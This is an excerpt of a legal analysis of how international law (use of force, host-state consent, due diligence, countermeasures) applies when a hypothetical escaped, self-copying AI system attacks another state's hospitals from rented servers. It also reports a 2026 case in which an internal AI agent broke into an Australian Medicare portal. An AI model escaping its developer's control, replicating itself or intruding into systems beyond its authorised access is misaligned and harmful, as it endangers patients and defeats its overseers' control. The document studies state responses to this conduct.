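Critics of foreseeability object that almost anything can be foreseen. Buchan replies that the test covers only what a reasonable state would have expected. But the objection is stronger for AI than he allows. He accepts that nearly every effect of an inadequately tested system is foreseeable, and developers often can't predict how their systems will behave after release. For the most autonomous systems, his test could come close to making states responsible for everything that goes wrong.

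On this view, a government that launched the system now disrupting State A's hospitals could not excuse itself by saying that nobody chose those targets. If no state launched it, the disruption does not breach Article 2(4) even under Buchan's test, because the article binds only states. Whether such a system can still carry out an armed attack is a separate dispute in the law of self-defence.

The same reasoning applies to State A's own operation. Suppose State A takes the data centre offline, a hospital in State B loses its records and a patient dies. State A didn't intend the death, but it knew or could have found out that 300 customers shared the building. A court that accepted Buchan's test would probably treat the death as an effect of State A's operation.

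### How the four actions compare

Deleting the AI system's files is almost certainly neither force nor an armed attack. Buchan accepts that deleting data can be force, but only if it causes serious harm, and losing one unauthorised program is not serious harm. State B would have a better argument if the operators also mistakenly erased the data of a customer that ran an essential service.

Disabling the 40 servers is probably not a use of force if a technician can reinstall the operating system. The answer is less certain if the firmware is ruined. SecurityWeek quotes the Tallinn experts as agreeing that any cyber operation that damages objects is at least a use of force, and a server that needs new parts looks damaged. If the harm must also be serious, as Buchan argues, the loss of 40 replaceable machines probably doesn't qualify. Hardly any government outside the United States would call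 it an armed attack.

Taking the whole data centre offline is the hardest case to classify, because the effects depend on who its customers are. A few hours without online shops would probably not count as a use of force, even in France's view. A long outage at banks or hospitals might, at least in the view of Norway and Ireland. The method also matters, because cutting the network connections leaves the equipment intact, while tampering with the cooling could destroy it, which would make the operation more like Stuxnet. The operation is unlikely to count as an armed attack unless people die or essential services fail for a long time.

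Repeated shutdowns could change that assessment. The Tallinn experts, France, Singapore and NATO all accept that a series of related operations can together amount to an armed attack. If copies of the AI system keep appearing in State B and State A keeps shutting down data centres to remove them, State B could argue that the combined effects amount to an armed attack.

A physical strike on servers is a use of force. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes bombardment and the use of any weapons against another state's territory. Article 2(4) mentions territorial integrity and political independence, but its drafters intended what the 1945 record calls an "absolute all-inclusive prohibition", so it would cover a strike even if State A wanted none of State B's territory and had no quarrel with its independence. A missile that destroys the building or kills its staff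 would very probably be an armed attack too, while a small charge that wrecks one empty server room might not be. A Just Security analysis of Iran's 2026 strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf considered only the law of armed conflict, not the Charter question. Without State B's consent or Security Council authorisation, a strike would be lawful only if State A had a right of self-defence. If it had none, State B would probably have a right of self-defence against State A.

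## Can the host state give permission, and can it be arranged in advance?

With State B's permission, State A could delete the AI system's files without needing any other justification towards State B. Because consent is an exception to the ban on force, permission could in principle even cover a physical strike. A government willing to allow that would normally send its own technicians to unplug the 40 servers. Permission matters more when State B has nobody who can shut them down, or when nobody in its government can be reached, for example in the middle of the night. If nobody can be reached, State A can rely only on permission that State B gave beforehand.

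### What counts as consent

Under Article 20 of the ILC Articles, State B's consent protects State A only if the consent is valid and the operation stays within the limits of that consent. According to the Commission's commentary, reprinted in the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012), consent can be given in advance or while the act is under way. If State B approves only afterwards, it waives its claim instead. The result for State A is much the same, but State A would have acted without knowing whether State B would approve.

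Consent must come from someone with authority to give it, and who that is depends on the act. Only the head of a diplomatic mission, for example, can let the host country's police into an embassy. No rule identifies the official who may let foreign operators into a data centre, and State B's interior ministry, defence ministry and cyber agency might each claim the power. If State B's computer emergency team tells State A to go ahead, the permission may be invalid if State A knew or should have known that the team couldn't give it.

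State B must also give its consent freely and clearly. Error, fraud, corruption or coercion can invalidate consent, so State A risks invalidating it by hiding the chance that its operation will crash other customers' servers. State A also may not presume consent on the ground that State B would have agreed if asked, even though hardly any government wants a runaway AI system attacking hospitals from its territory.

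However, a state can consent through its conduct. In 1910 the Indian nationalist Vinayak Savarkar escaped from a British ship at Marseille, and a French gendarme helped the British recapture him. An arbitral tribunal found no violation of French sovereignty. On that reasoning, State A might have consent if State B's cyber agency knowingly handed over the passwords, though written consent would be safer.

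Permission covers only the acts and the period agreed. In the Commission's examples, permission for commercial flights doesn't cover military ones, and permission to station foreign troops for a set period doesn't cover a longer stay. If State B lets State A delete files from the 40 servers before midnight, that doesn't cover corrupting their firmware, or deleting anything the next morning. Breaking a side condition is less serious. A visiting force that doesn't pay its rent has acted wrongfully, but that doesn't make it an army of occupation. Similarly, if State A reports late on an authorised deletion, the deletion itself probably remains lawful.

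State B can also withdraw its consent. In *Armed Activities* (2005), a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the International Court of Justice held that the Congo could withdraw its consent to the presence of Ugandan troops without any particular formality. A treaty can require notice, however. The right to withdraw is less useful to State B than it was to the Congo, because troops can still leave after consent ends, but a deletion may be finished before State B reconsiders.

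### Why the company's agreement is not enough

The cloud company that rents out the servers may answer a request faster than State B's government, but it can't consent on State B's behalf. Article 20 covers only consent by states. The Commission accepts that a company's consent can matter where a particular rule gives it effect, as when an investor agrees to arbitration. The consent exception in Article 32 of the Budapest Convention is one such rule, but it covers only access to data. No comparable rule lets a company authorise a foreign state to disable servers.

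The company can still shut down the servers itself. Cloud contracts usually let the provider cut off a customer whose machines are attacking others, and a company that decides on its own to do so doesn't violate State B's sovereignty. State A should request the shutdown rather than order it, so that it doesn't count as State A's act. In the hypothetical case, this request is probably the best first step, but it fails if the company is slow or unwilling, or has lost control of the machines.

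The government of the country where the company is headquartered may be able to order a shutdown, because states can claim jurisdiction over their own companies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total investment. The estimate is rough, partly because the review couldn't identify an operator for 53% of the projects.

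But that power is over the company, not State B's territory. A US order to an American cloud provider might stop the 40 servers, but the US can't permit State A's military to break into them. State C, the developer's state, can't either. It may agree that its company's stolen model should be erased, but that removes only State C's own objections.

### Ship-boarding agreements

States already have agreements on boarding ships that deal with governments that don't answer a request for permission. On the high seas, a warship's crew generally needs permission from a ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, before boarding it. In 2004 the United States began signing agreements that speed up this process for ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction or related materials.

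The U.S. State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* (2004) gives the flag state four hours to answer a request to search one of its ships. The requesting state provides the ship's name, its position and the reason for suspicion. The flag state can search the ship itself, authorise the search, join in or refuse. If it acknowledges the request but doesn't answer within four hours, the agreement treats it as having authorised the search. According to the Arms Control Association, the agreements with Liberia and Panama allow only two hours.

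Silence counts as consent here because the flag state agreed to that rule when it signed. The Commission forbids a state from presuming what another state would have wanted, but State A wouldn't be doing that.

The U.S. State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Belize* (2005) is more restrictive. Belize has two hours to reply but may ask for more time. If it doesn't reply, US officials must contact it again to find out why. They may then board to check the ship's nationality only if they can't reach Belize, and may search the ship only if it turns out to be Belizean.

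A 2005 protocol to a treaty on violence at sea lets a state agree in advance that others may board a ship flying its flag if it doesn't answer a request to confirm the ship's nationality within four hours. In a declaration listed in Verdragenbank's *Protocol of 2005 to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts*, Denmark explained that its authorisation means only that it won't complain of an infringement of its sovereignty. That wording might suit a host government that couldn't say publicly that it had invited a foreign military into a data centre.

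These agreements have three gaps that matter for servers. They apply in international waters, while a data centre is on land and under the host state's full authority. If the flag state doesn't reply by the deadline, the requesting state may search the ship but may not seize or destroy its cargo. The time limit also starts only when the flag state acknowledges the request, so if it never does, the deadline never arrives.

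### Invited cyber teams

"Hunt forward" operations come closer to State A's problem. At the host government's invitation, the US military sends cyber specialists abroad to look for intruders on foreign networks alongside the host's own defenders. MeriTalk (2024) reported 22 deployments in 2023, up from about five in 2018. US Cyber Command told the Senate Armed Services Committee in April 2026 that it had carried out more than two dozen missions in 2025 and had sent teams to over 30 countries in recent years.

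Governments do let foreign military operators into their networks, although some prefer to keep it secret. But they agree only to narrow tasks. According to GovCIO Media's *Cyber Command Finishes its First ‘Hunt Forward’ Operation in Latin America*, the teams help hosts detect malicious activity on government and military networks and share what they find. That kind of invitation wouldn't cover deleting a program in a commercial data centre. It is also slow to arrange, since the two governments have to plan the visit and the team has to travel. It would help State A mainly if a team were already in State B and the government there could widen the team's mandate by phone.

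### The cybercrime treaties

The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention, which opened for signature in 2022, covers emergencies, which it defines as situations with a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety. An attack on hospital networks could easily qualify. Under Article 9, State A's round-the-clock contact point could ask State B's contact point for immediate help in getting data from a provider in State B, without a formal request for legal assistance. Article 10 speeds up the handling of formal requests. Neither article sets a deadline in hours or treats silence as agreement.

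Both articles are about obtaining evidence. Knowing who rented the 40 servers would help State A, but it wouldn't stop the servers. The 2024 UN Convention against Cybercrime also has a round-the-clock network for help with investigations and evidence. Its Article 5 bars a member from performing functions on another member's territory that the other member's law reserves for its own authorities.

Both conventions do require members to give their own authorities the power to remove data, or make it inaccessible, on computers they have lawfully searched. State B's police could use that power against the AI system after a request from State A. The conventions therefore give State A a quick way to ask for help, but they don't permit State A to act itself if State B doesn't help.

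### The draft superintelligence treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a much broader permission. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the members of their proposed treaty and would initially be the only countries on the Executive Council that governs it.

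Under Article XII, a member could take "Protective Actions" if it had credible evidence that anyone was developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or was about to. These could include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The action would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Outside emergencies, members would first try steps such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review each action.

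This is very loose as consent between members, because the member that wants to strike judges the evidence itself and the treaty text requires no prior approval. The African Union's founding treaty also gives advance permission for intervention, in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, but the decision belongs to the Union's assembly of heads of state. Loose limits make disputes more likely, because a member whose data centre was destroyed could say that the strike was disproportionate and therefore outside its consent.

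The draft also claims to authorise action against non-members, including states that have withdrawn, but that doesn't amount to their consent. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't agreed to them. If State B never joined, the other members could promise not to punish State A for a strike, but they couldn't give up State B's rights. The draft invokes self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but the Charter prevails over other treaties under Article 103, so members can't widen that exception against non-members. State A would have to show that self-defence under the Charter already covered its action.

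In the hypothetical case, the draft might not help even if both states were members. If the 40 servers held modern AI chips, they could well exceed the draft's limit on chips outside monitored facilities, which is the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s. But Article XII is aimed at superintelligence, and a system that disrupts hospitals may not be superintelligent.

Article VII of the draft is less dramatic but seems more useful. It allows for mechanisms built into chips that would let the Executive Council switch the chips off remotely if it couldn't verify that their owners were complying. A host state that accepted these mechanisms would be consenting to one specific act on identifiable machines, and nobody would have to break into anything. However, someone else might learn to use the switch, and Scher and colleagues concede that current technology for monitoring chips remotely probably has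 security holes.

### A sample clause

States A and B could combine parts of these models in a short agreement, which would apply equally to servers in either country:

1. *Trigger.* A state may make a request if it has technical evidence that an AI system on identified servers in the other state is endangering lives or essential services, and that the company renting out the servers hasn't stopped it.
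2. *Contact point.* Each state keeps an office open around the clock with authority to answer. An automatic receipt starts the clock.
3. *Deadline.* The host state has two hours to shut the system down itself, authorise the other state to do so, propose a joint operation, refuse or ask once for two more hours. If it doesn't respond, the requesting state must try a second, named official for 30 minutes. After that, silence counts as permission.
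4. *Permitted action.* Silence permits the requesting state to stop the program and encrypt its files on the listed servers, with the key going to the host state. Deleting the files or disabling the servers requires express permission. The clause never covers taking the data centre offline or striking it.
5. *Reporting.* The requesting state reports as soon as it finishes and hands over full logs within 48 hours, including how it got in.
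6. *Compensation.* The requesting state pays for damage to other customers, even if it followed the clause.

Suppose State A sends its request at 2:00 and nobody in State B answers. At 4:00 State A starts calling the second official, and at 4:30 its operators may enter the 40 servers. They stop the program and encrypt the model weights, but leave the servers working. In the morning, State B has a report and the decryption key, and can decide for itself whether to delete the files or keep them as evidence.

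The automatic receipt closes the gap in the ship-boarding agreements. Encryption follows the agreements' distinction between searching a ship and disposing of its cargo, because State B can still undo it. The compensation rule settles a question that Article 27 of the ILC Articles leaves open, and it gives State A a reason to be careful in a building with 300 customers.

### Who would sign it, and whether it is fast enough

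Host states may object that advance consent is a blank permission to hack them. The ship-boarding agreements are weaker evidence than they seem that states would agree to it. The Marshall Islands, Liberia and Panama register many foreign-owned ships, and a search at sea affects these states little, whereas a data centre may hold a government's own records. According to the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, over 60 countries have some kind of maritime law enforcement agreement with the United States, but agreeing to police the sea together is different from allowing foreign operations on one's own territory. The African Union's members, which take a strict view of sovereignty, would probably want many safeguards.

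The clause gives limited permission, though, because a state that keeps its contact point staffed can refuse every request. The state gives up control only when it fails to answer, so the clause doesn't help against a host that wants the AI system to keep running.

Powerful states may be just as reluctant. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States has 54% of the world's computing capacity, so under a reciprocal clause it might receive more requests than any other state. The US government seems very unlikely to let a foreign military into a Virginia data centre because an official missed a call. A realistic first version would probably include a few allies and cover only commercial servers that each government had listed in advance.

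The opposite objection is that two and a half hours is too long, because an AI system that can copy itself might leave the 40 servers in minutes, possibly for a country that has signed no such agreement. This timetable is still quick for diplomacy, and far quicker than the draft superintelligence treaty's procedure for suspected violations, which gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify. The clause also assumes State A knows which country the servers are in.

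The two states could drop the waiting period for the mildest step, so that State A could pause the program at once while notifying State B. This would allow a faster response, but the agreement would be even harder to get signed. More signatories would also help. For example, the U.S. State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Panama* (2004) allows Panama to extend the same boarding rights to other countries that accept the conditions, and to revoke them by written notice with immediate effect.

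A wait of two and a half hours is probably tolerable if the attack comes from servers that stay put. Meanwhile, State A can block, within its own networks, traffic from the 40 servers. It needs nobody's permission for that, and blocking the traffic might keep the hospitals running until the deadline passes.

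## What must a state do about a dangerous AI system on its own territory?

State B can refuse to let State A act on its territory, but it may then itself have to deal with the AI system. When a state knows that harm to other states is coming from its territory, the duty of due diligence requires it to take feasible steps against that harm. State B can breach this duty by doing nothing, even though the AI system's conduct is not attributable to it. Governments disagree about whether the duty is binding in cyberspace and about how much a state has to know before it must act.

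### The Corfu Channel judgment

The usual starting point is *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), in which the International Court of Justice ruled against Albania over the mines in its waters and against Britain for sweeping them. Britain suspected two Yugoslav warships of laying the mines but couldn't prove it, and the Court never found out who had. It still held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, because no state may "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights.

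The Court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence that Albania knew about the mines, as long as the evidence left no room for reasonable doubt, because a foreign victim can rarely collect evidence inside another state. The mines' presence in Albanian waters did not prove knowledge by itself. But Albania had watched the channel closely enough to fire at passing ships. Laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, partly within about 500 metres of the shore. In a test on a moonless night, observers at an Albanian lookout post could see and hear a blacked-out boat. Albania had also protested strongly about the British minesweepers but not about the mines.

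Albania's vigilance therefore counted against it. By the same reasoning, a government that inspects most of its country's internet traffic would find it harder to claim it knew nothing about an AI system there.

The Court held that Albania should have announced the minefield and warned the approaching ships. Albanian lookouts had reported the ships almost two hours before the first explosion, which left enough time for a warning. The Court did not say that Albania also had to remove the mines. This suggests that State B must at least tell State A what it knows.

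Albania's failure did not entitle Britain to clear the mines itself. Britain announced the sweep in advance, and Albania objected and proposed a joint commission to decide which waters the sweep could cover. Britain went ahead, pleading extreme urgency. It argued that it had permission from Greece, to which an international mine-clearance body had assigned the channel, but nobody had consulted Albania about the assignment. The Court rejected this argument, along with Britain's claims that it needed the evidence and was entitled to self-help, and ruled unanimously against Britain. It treated Albania's inaction and slow diplomatic replies only as extenuating circumstances for Britain's action.

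The judgment counts against State A. Britain's minesweeping was unlawful even though the mines had already killed people, Albania had done nothing about them, and the sweep caused no damage. The only remedy was a declaration that Britain had broken the law, but Albania had not asked for money, and State B might do so if State A wiped 40 servers. The Court rejected a general right to remove dangers from another state's territory, but it did not consider countermeasures or necessity in their modern form, so the judgment does not rule out those defences for State A.

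### The elements of the duty

The Tallinn Manual applies the Corfu Channel principle to cyber operations in two rules, which Jensen (2018), one of the experts who wrote the manual, describes in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*. Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence so that nobody uses its territory for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires it to take all feasible measures to end such operations.

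Knowledge can be actual or constructive. A state has constructive knowledge if it should have known about the operation in the normal course of events. In CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, which collects governments' positions, Norway says a state is more likely to be at fault for missing well-known, easily detected malware than for missing something sophisticated and new. New Zealand would require actual knowledge. The African Union accepts constructive knowledge but would consider what the particular state had the resources to detect.

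The harm must be serious. The Tallinn experts couldn't say exactly how serious, but they agreed that it need not include injuries or physical damage. Denmark excludes inconveniences and minor disruptions. The Czech Republic gives serious consequences for medical facilities as an example of sufficient harm, so the disruption of State A's hospitals would probably qualify.

The operation must also affect a right of State A, which can be hard to show. Because only states can violate sovereignty, one could argue that the AI system has infringed no right of State A. Several governments add to the difficulty by limiting the duty to "internationally wrongful acts", which only states and international organisations can commit.

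Like the Tallinn experts, CCDCOE extends the duty to private operations if their consequences are serious enough. This seems right, because victims most need the duty when no state can be held responsible for the operation itself. Switzerland says that the duty applies in particular to private hackers whose conduct is not attributable to a state. In the Corfu Channel case, too, the Court didn't need to establish whether a state had laid the mines.

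Finally, State B must take measures that are reasonably available and practical, but it can choose among them. If it does what it reasonably can, it has complied even if the AI system keeps running. The Netherlands says it could ask another country to shut down servers used in an attack, whether or not a state was responsible. State A is in almost the same situation. Estonia includes accepting assistance among the possible measures, so a host state without the necessary technicians should at least consider an offer of help.

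A poor state doesn't have to do as much as a rich one, but Austria expects every state to maintain a minimum of government infrastructure for dealing with cyber activities on its territory. On that view, State B could not use its lack of a cyber agency as an excuse.

### Is the duty binding in cyberspace?

CCDCOE lists twelve states that treat due diligence as binding in cyberspace, including France, Germany and Japan. The African Union, Ireland, Austria and Costa Rica agree. Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are not convinced. In 2015 a UN group of government experts said only that states "should" not knowingly allow wrongful cyber operations from their territory. The United Kingdom argues that states would not have called this a non-binding norm if there were already enough practice to make it law. Jensen's simpler explanation is that states don't like the responsibility.

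The British argument assumes that due diligence needs separate state practice to apply in cyberspace. Supporters of the duty start with a general rule about territory and see no reason to exempt servers. Their view seems better, since lawyers apply the ban on force to new weapons without asking for separate practice. Canada, which is still studying the question, also points out that agreeing on a voluntary norm doesn't rule out a binding rule.

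The United States says it has not found the practice and opinio juris needed for a general obligation of due diligence. Yet it says that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps to address such activity". It doesn't explain the legal basis for this duty. State A should therefore notify State B even if State B shares the American doubts.

### Prevention and monitoring

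Even governments that accept the duty generally reject an obligation to monitor all networks on their territory. The Tallinn experts also saw no duty to take preventive measures. Jensen thinks this leaves victims badly exposed, because the host state may learn of an operation only after it has done enough damage for the victim to trace it. The victim then has to wait while the host state decides whether to believe the accusation, checks it and works out what it can do. If an AI system copies itself from country to country, the victim may have to repeat this process in each one.

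Some governments would go a little further than the Manual. Costa Rica expects states to exercise reasonable vigilance and provide basic protection, such as cybercrime laws and a computer emergency response team. Ireland says a state must act if it knows of an identifiable risk that someone in its jurisdiction intends to carry out harmful cyber activities.

This matters if State A discovers the AI system before it has attacked anyone. Canada expects a state to stop harmful activity that is "temporally imminent", so State B might have to act if the system had already broken into hospital networks and was about to encrypt their records. The case for a duty to act would be much weaker if the system were merely capable of doing so. Ireland's test is also hard to apply here because it assumes that someone intends the harm.

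### Trail Smelter and the climate opinion

Environmental law is stricter about prevention. The *Trail Smelter* arbitration concerned sulphur dioxide from a private smelter in Canada that had damaged crops and forests in Washington State. The tribunal held in 1941 that a state may not permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Canada had to pay compensation, and the smelter had to follow detailed emission controls. The award is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because Canada had already agreed by treaty to pay for earlier damage.

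The International Court of Justice built on this idea in *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay. It held that if an industrial project may cause significant harm across a border, the state must have its environmental impact assessed before it goes ahead. In a unanimous advisory opinion in July 2025, the Court found that states have a duty under customary international law to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that the standard of due diligence is stringent because the threat is so serious. It also said that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate emissions by private companies. Advisory opinions don't bind states, but governments and courts take them seriously.

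In these cases, the duty begins when there is a risk of significant harm, even if the activity is lawful and nothing has gone wrong yet. If the same standard applied to AI, a government would have to act before receiving a complaint by supervising companies that build dangerous systems, requiring them to assess the risks, and warning other states that might suffer harm.

Governments disagree on whether this standard applies in cyberspace. Norway applies due diligence to any hazardous activity that risks harm across borders. Costa Rica extends the duty of prevention to non-physical harm caused through computers, although the International Law Commission limited its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm to physical consequences. Israel objects that a government typically controls or oversees a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. Jensen adds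 that pollution is usually easier to see and trace, and that it often harms the host state before it reaches the neighbour, which gives the host state a reason to stop it.

These objections are convincing for the 40 rented servers, which look much like any others from outside, but less so for the company that built the AI system. A leading AI developer is a known company with large facilities, and its government can inspect it much as it would a smelter. The case for a stricter standard is therefore stronger against the developer's state than against a host state that doesn't know the system is there. However, no court has applied the environmental standard to AI, so this is an argument about how the law could develop.

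### The developer's state

Schmitt and Watts note that State C may regulate its company's cyber activities abroad. That permission does not by itself require State C to do so.

The Tallinn rules concern a state's territory and the infrastructure under its governmental control. Under them, State C probably has no duty to State A, because the attack is coming from State B. Ireland's version also covers operations by people within a state's jurisdiction, but it doesn't quite fit this case either, since State C's company isn't running the stolen or escaped copy. State C would have a clearer duty if the company were still controlling the system remotely.

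Under the environmental standard, State C would be judged mainly on what it did before the system got out. If State C knew that the company's security was poor and ignored the problem, State A would have a plausible complaint. After the escape, State C could still order the company to help identify the system's files and explain how to stop the system. That help may be more useful to State B than any general warning.

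### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. Someone had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Before it got into the portal, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency.

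OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The company did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed an address for public tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, or deleted any data. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not learn of the incident until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

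The government went public later that month. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*), and officials were furious that the disclosure had taken months. The government set up a taskforce and had its agencies carry out a rapid review. The breach has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

A due diligence claim against the United States would have been difficult. If the agent ran on American servers, the United States was both the host state and the developer's state. But OpenAI's knowledge did not automatically count as the government's, so Australia would have had to show that American officials knew or should have known about the intrusion. The harm was probably also too small for the Tallinn test. The intrusion was over before anyone reported it, so there was no ongoing operation to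 stop.

Australia's own legal position would not have helped it much. In 2020, Australia said that a state aware of an "internationally wrongful act" coming from its territory should take reasonable steps to end it. Read literally, that doesn't cover a private company's AI agent, because the agent's conduct is not the act of a state. The environmental standard would suit Australia better, because Australia could then ask whether the United States had properly supervised OpenAI's testing.

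### State B before and after a warning

Before State A contacts it, State B has probably done nothing wrong. The AI system is using 40 of 10,000 servers in a commercial data centre, and State B has no general duty to inspect what 300 customers are running. That could change if its police had received reports about those servers and not acted on them, or if the system was using an attack method that State B's cyber agency already knew how to detect. The cloud company's suspicions would not be enough unless the company had passed them on to the government.

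A good warning changes State B's legal position within hours. State A should identify the servers, describe the harm to its hospitals and include logs that State B can check. It should send the warning to an office that can act on it, because the Medicare email shows how long an urgent message can sit in the wrong inbox. Japan gives a credible notification as an example of what can trigger the duty, though in its example the host state also supports the attackers. The Netherlands and Austria don't require that support.

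State B may check the evidence before it acts, but it can't simply reply that it knows nothing. The International Court of Justice said in 1949 that a state in this position may have to explain, up to a point, what it has done to find out. In Austria's view, for example, a state breaches its duty if it receives a warning about a criminal hacking group, rejects the allegation and refuses to investigate.

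If the evidence holds up, State B can ask the cloud company to suspend the 40 accounts, or order it to do so if it refuses. This costs little and doesn't affect other customers, so it would be hard to argue that it isn't feasible. Disconnecting the servers and keeping their disks as evidence would also satisfy the duty. If the AI system has already copied itself to another country by then, State B is not at fault, but it should share what it knows about where the copy went.

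If State B's officials instead try to stop the system but lack the necessary skills, State B has not breached the duty, at least if it tells State A and seriously considers State A's offer of help. A few governments would still let State A use force under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine if the attack were grave enough, but France expressly rejects this. If State B could suspend the accounts with one phone call and decides not to, it is in breach, and State A can start to consider countermeasures.

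## If the host state fails in its duty, may others take countermeasures?

Once State B is in breach of due diligence, State A may be able to enter the 40 servers lawfully as a countermeasure. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that an injured state takes to make a wrongdoing state stop and repair the damage. Under Article 22 of the ILC Articles, such an act is not wrongful towards the state it targets if it meets the conditions in Articles 49 to 54. Those conditions are easier to apply to suspending a treaty or freezing a bank account than to breaking into a data centre.

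State A doesn't need this justification for acts that are unfriendly but lawful, which lawyers call retorsion. It can stop voluntary aid to State B, for example, or recall its ambassador. Sakai's example is a state that uses control of its own infrastructure to cut off traffic from another state.

### A wrong by State B

In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice held that a countermeasure must respond to an earlier wrongful act by another state and be directed against that state. The attack on State A's hospitals is not such an act, because the AI system's conduct is not attributable to State B. Yamaguchi sees the same problem with criminal gangs and politically motivated hackers, and points to due diligence as a way around it. State A would then be responding to State B's failure to act, not to the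 attack.

State A may not take countermeasures if State B neither knew nor should have known about the AI system, or if State B did what it reasonably could. State A's patients are in just as much danger in those cases, but State B has not breached its duty. *The Obligation Within the Obligation* (Okwori, 2026) treats monitoring as part of due diligence, which would put more host states in breach. Most governments reject a general duty to monitor, so State A would be unwise to rely on this interpretation.

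State A would have trouble accusing State B of breaching its duty of due diligence if State A itself doubts, as the United Kingdom and Israel do, that this duty is binding in cyberspace.

Timing is another difficulty because, according to Sakai, the Tallinn Manual excludes pre-emptive and preventive countermeasures. Yamaguchi considers malware that is already installed and in contact with its controller but hasn't yet done anything. He suggests that a state might treat the installation as the wrongful act, or rely on an older wrong that the other state has never put right. If the AI system were lying dormant in State A's hospital networks, State A would also have to show that State B already had a duty to stop it.

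State A also bears the risk of being mistaken. The International Law Commission wrote that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril", so an honest belief that State B was in breach is not enough. The Czech Republic's *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* (2024) doesn't require the injured state to publish its evidence, but expects a reasonable assessment and sufficient certainty. If the dispute reached a tribunal, State A would probably need "clear and convincing evidence", which CCDCOE explains as evidence that its claims are substantially more likely than not to be true.

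Unlike in an ordinary cyber dispute, State A doesn't have to prove who launched the AI system, only that State B knew about it, could have acted and didn't. Proof that State B received a detailed warning and then said nothing for days would be good evidence. But State B's police may have been quietly working with the cloud company all along, in which case State A would have broken into servers in a country that was meeting its obligations.

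### Persuading a government or stopping a machine

Under Article 49, an injured state may take countermeasures only to induce the responsible state to comply. Freezing State B's government assets until it suspends the 40 accounts would fit this purpose. Deleting the AI system's files is different, because State A does the job itself and leaves little for State B to do. On a strict reading, deletion is not a countermeasure. It looks more like the self-help that Britain unsuccessfully pleaded in the Corfu Channel case.

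Sakai's summary of the Tallinn Manual supports a looser reading. In one example, a government refuses to release data about people displaced within its country. The injured state breaks into the database, takes the information and uses it to reunite separated families. The operation doesn't change the government's mind, but it obtains what the government should have provided. State A could similarly argue that State B owed it an end to the attack.

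The looser reading seems more sensible, since the stricter one would let State A disrupt State B's trade for months but not stop one program for an afternoon. The word "only" in Article 49 is still a real obstacle, but State A could reduce it by pausing the AI system and promising to withdraw as soon as State B's police secure the servers. State B could then still comply, and would have a reason to. Article 53 would require State A to end the measure once State B complied.

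State A could also put pressure on State B in an unrelated field, because a countermeasure need not involve the same kind of obligation as the original wrong. The law also allows the response to do somewhat more harm than the original wrong. In the *Air Service Agreement* arbitration (1978), France had refused to let an American airline switch to a different-sized aircraft in London on its way to Paris. The United States ordered a halt to Air France's flights to Los Angeles, and the tribunal found this proportionate. But such sanctions take weeks or months to work, so they would do little to help a hospital that can't open its patient records.

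### Can State A undo a deletion?

Countermeasures are supposed to be temporary. Article 49 requires a state to take them, as far as possible, in a way that allows it to resume performing the obligation it has set aside.

Read literally, this requirement concerns only whether State A can resume its obligation to respect State B's sovereignty. It can do so as soon as its operators log out, even if the deleted files can't be recovered. The Commission partly supports this reading, since it says that countermeasures should be reversible in terms of the two states' future legal relations. But it also warns that irreparable damage could amount to punishment, and says that a state with several lawful and effective options should choose one that lets it resume its obligations.

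A draft commentary by the International Law Commission (2001) went further in State A's favour. It accepted that countermeasures may unavoidably cause irreversible collateral damage, even though the state can resume its obligations afterwards. The final version omits that sentence but keeps the general point that reversing every effect may be impossible.

Stopping the program and encrypting its files, as in the sample clause on advance consent, is therefore easier to defend than deleting them. Deletion is easier to justify if encryption wouldn't work, for instance because the system can restart from a copy that State A can't encrypt. State A could also save a sealed copy for State B before deleting anything, but it would then hold a dangerous system itself.

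Wiping the operating system can be reversed with some effort. Ruining the firmware is the hardest to justify of the remote actions against the 40 servers, because it destroys equipment to remove a program that State A could probably have stopped another way.

### Warning, notice and urgency

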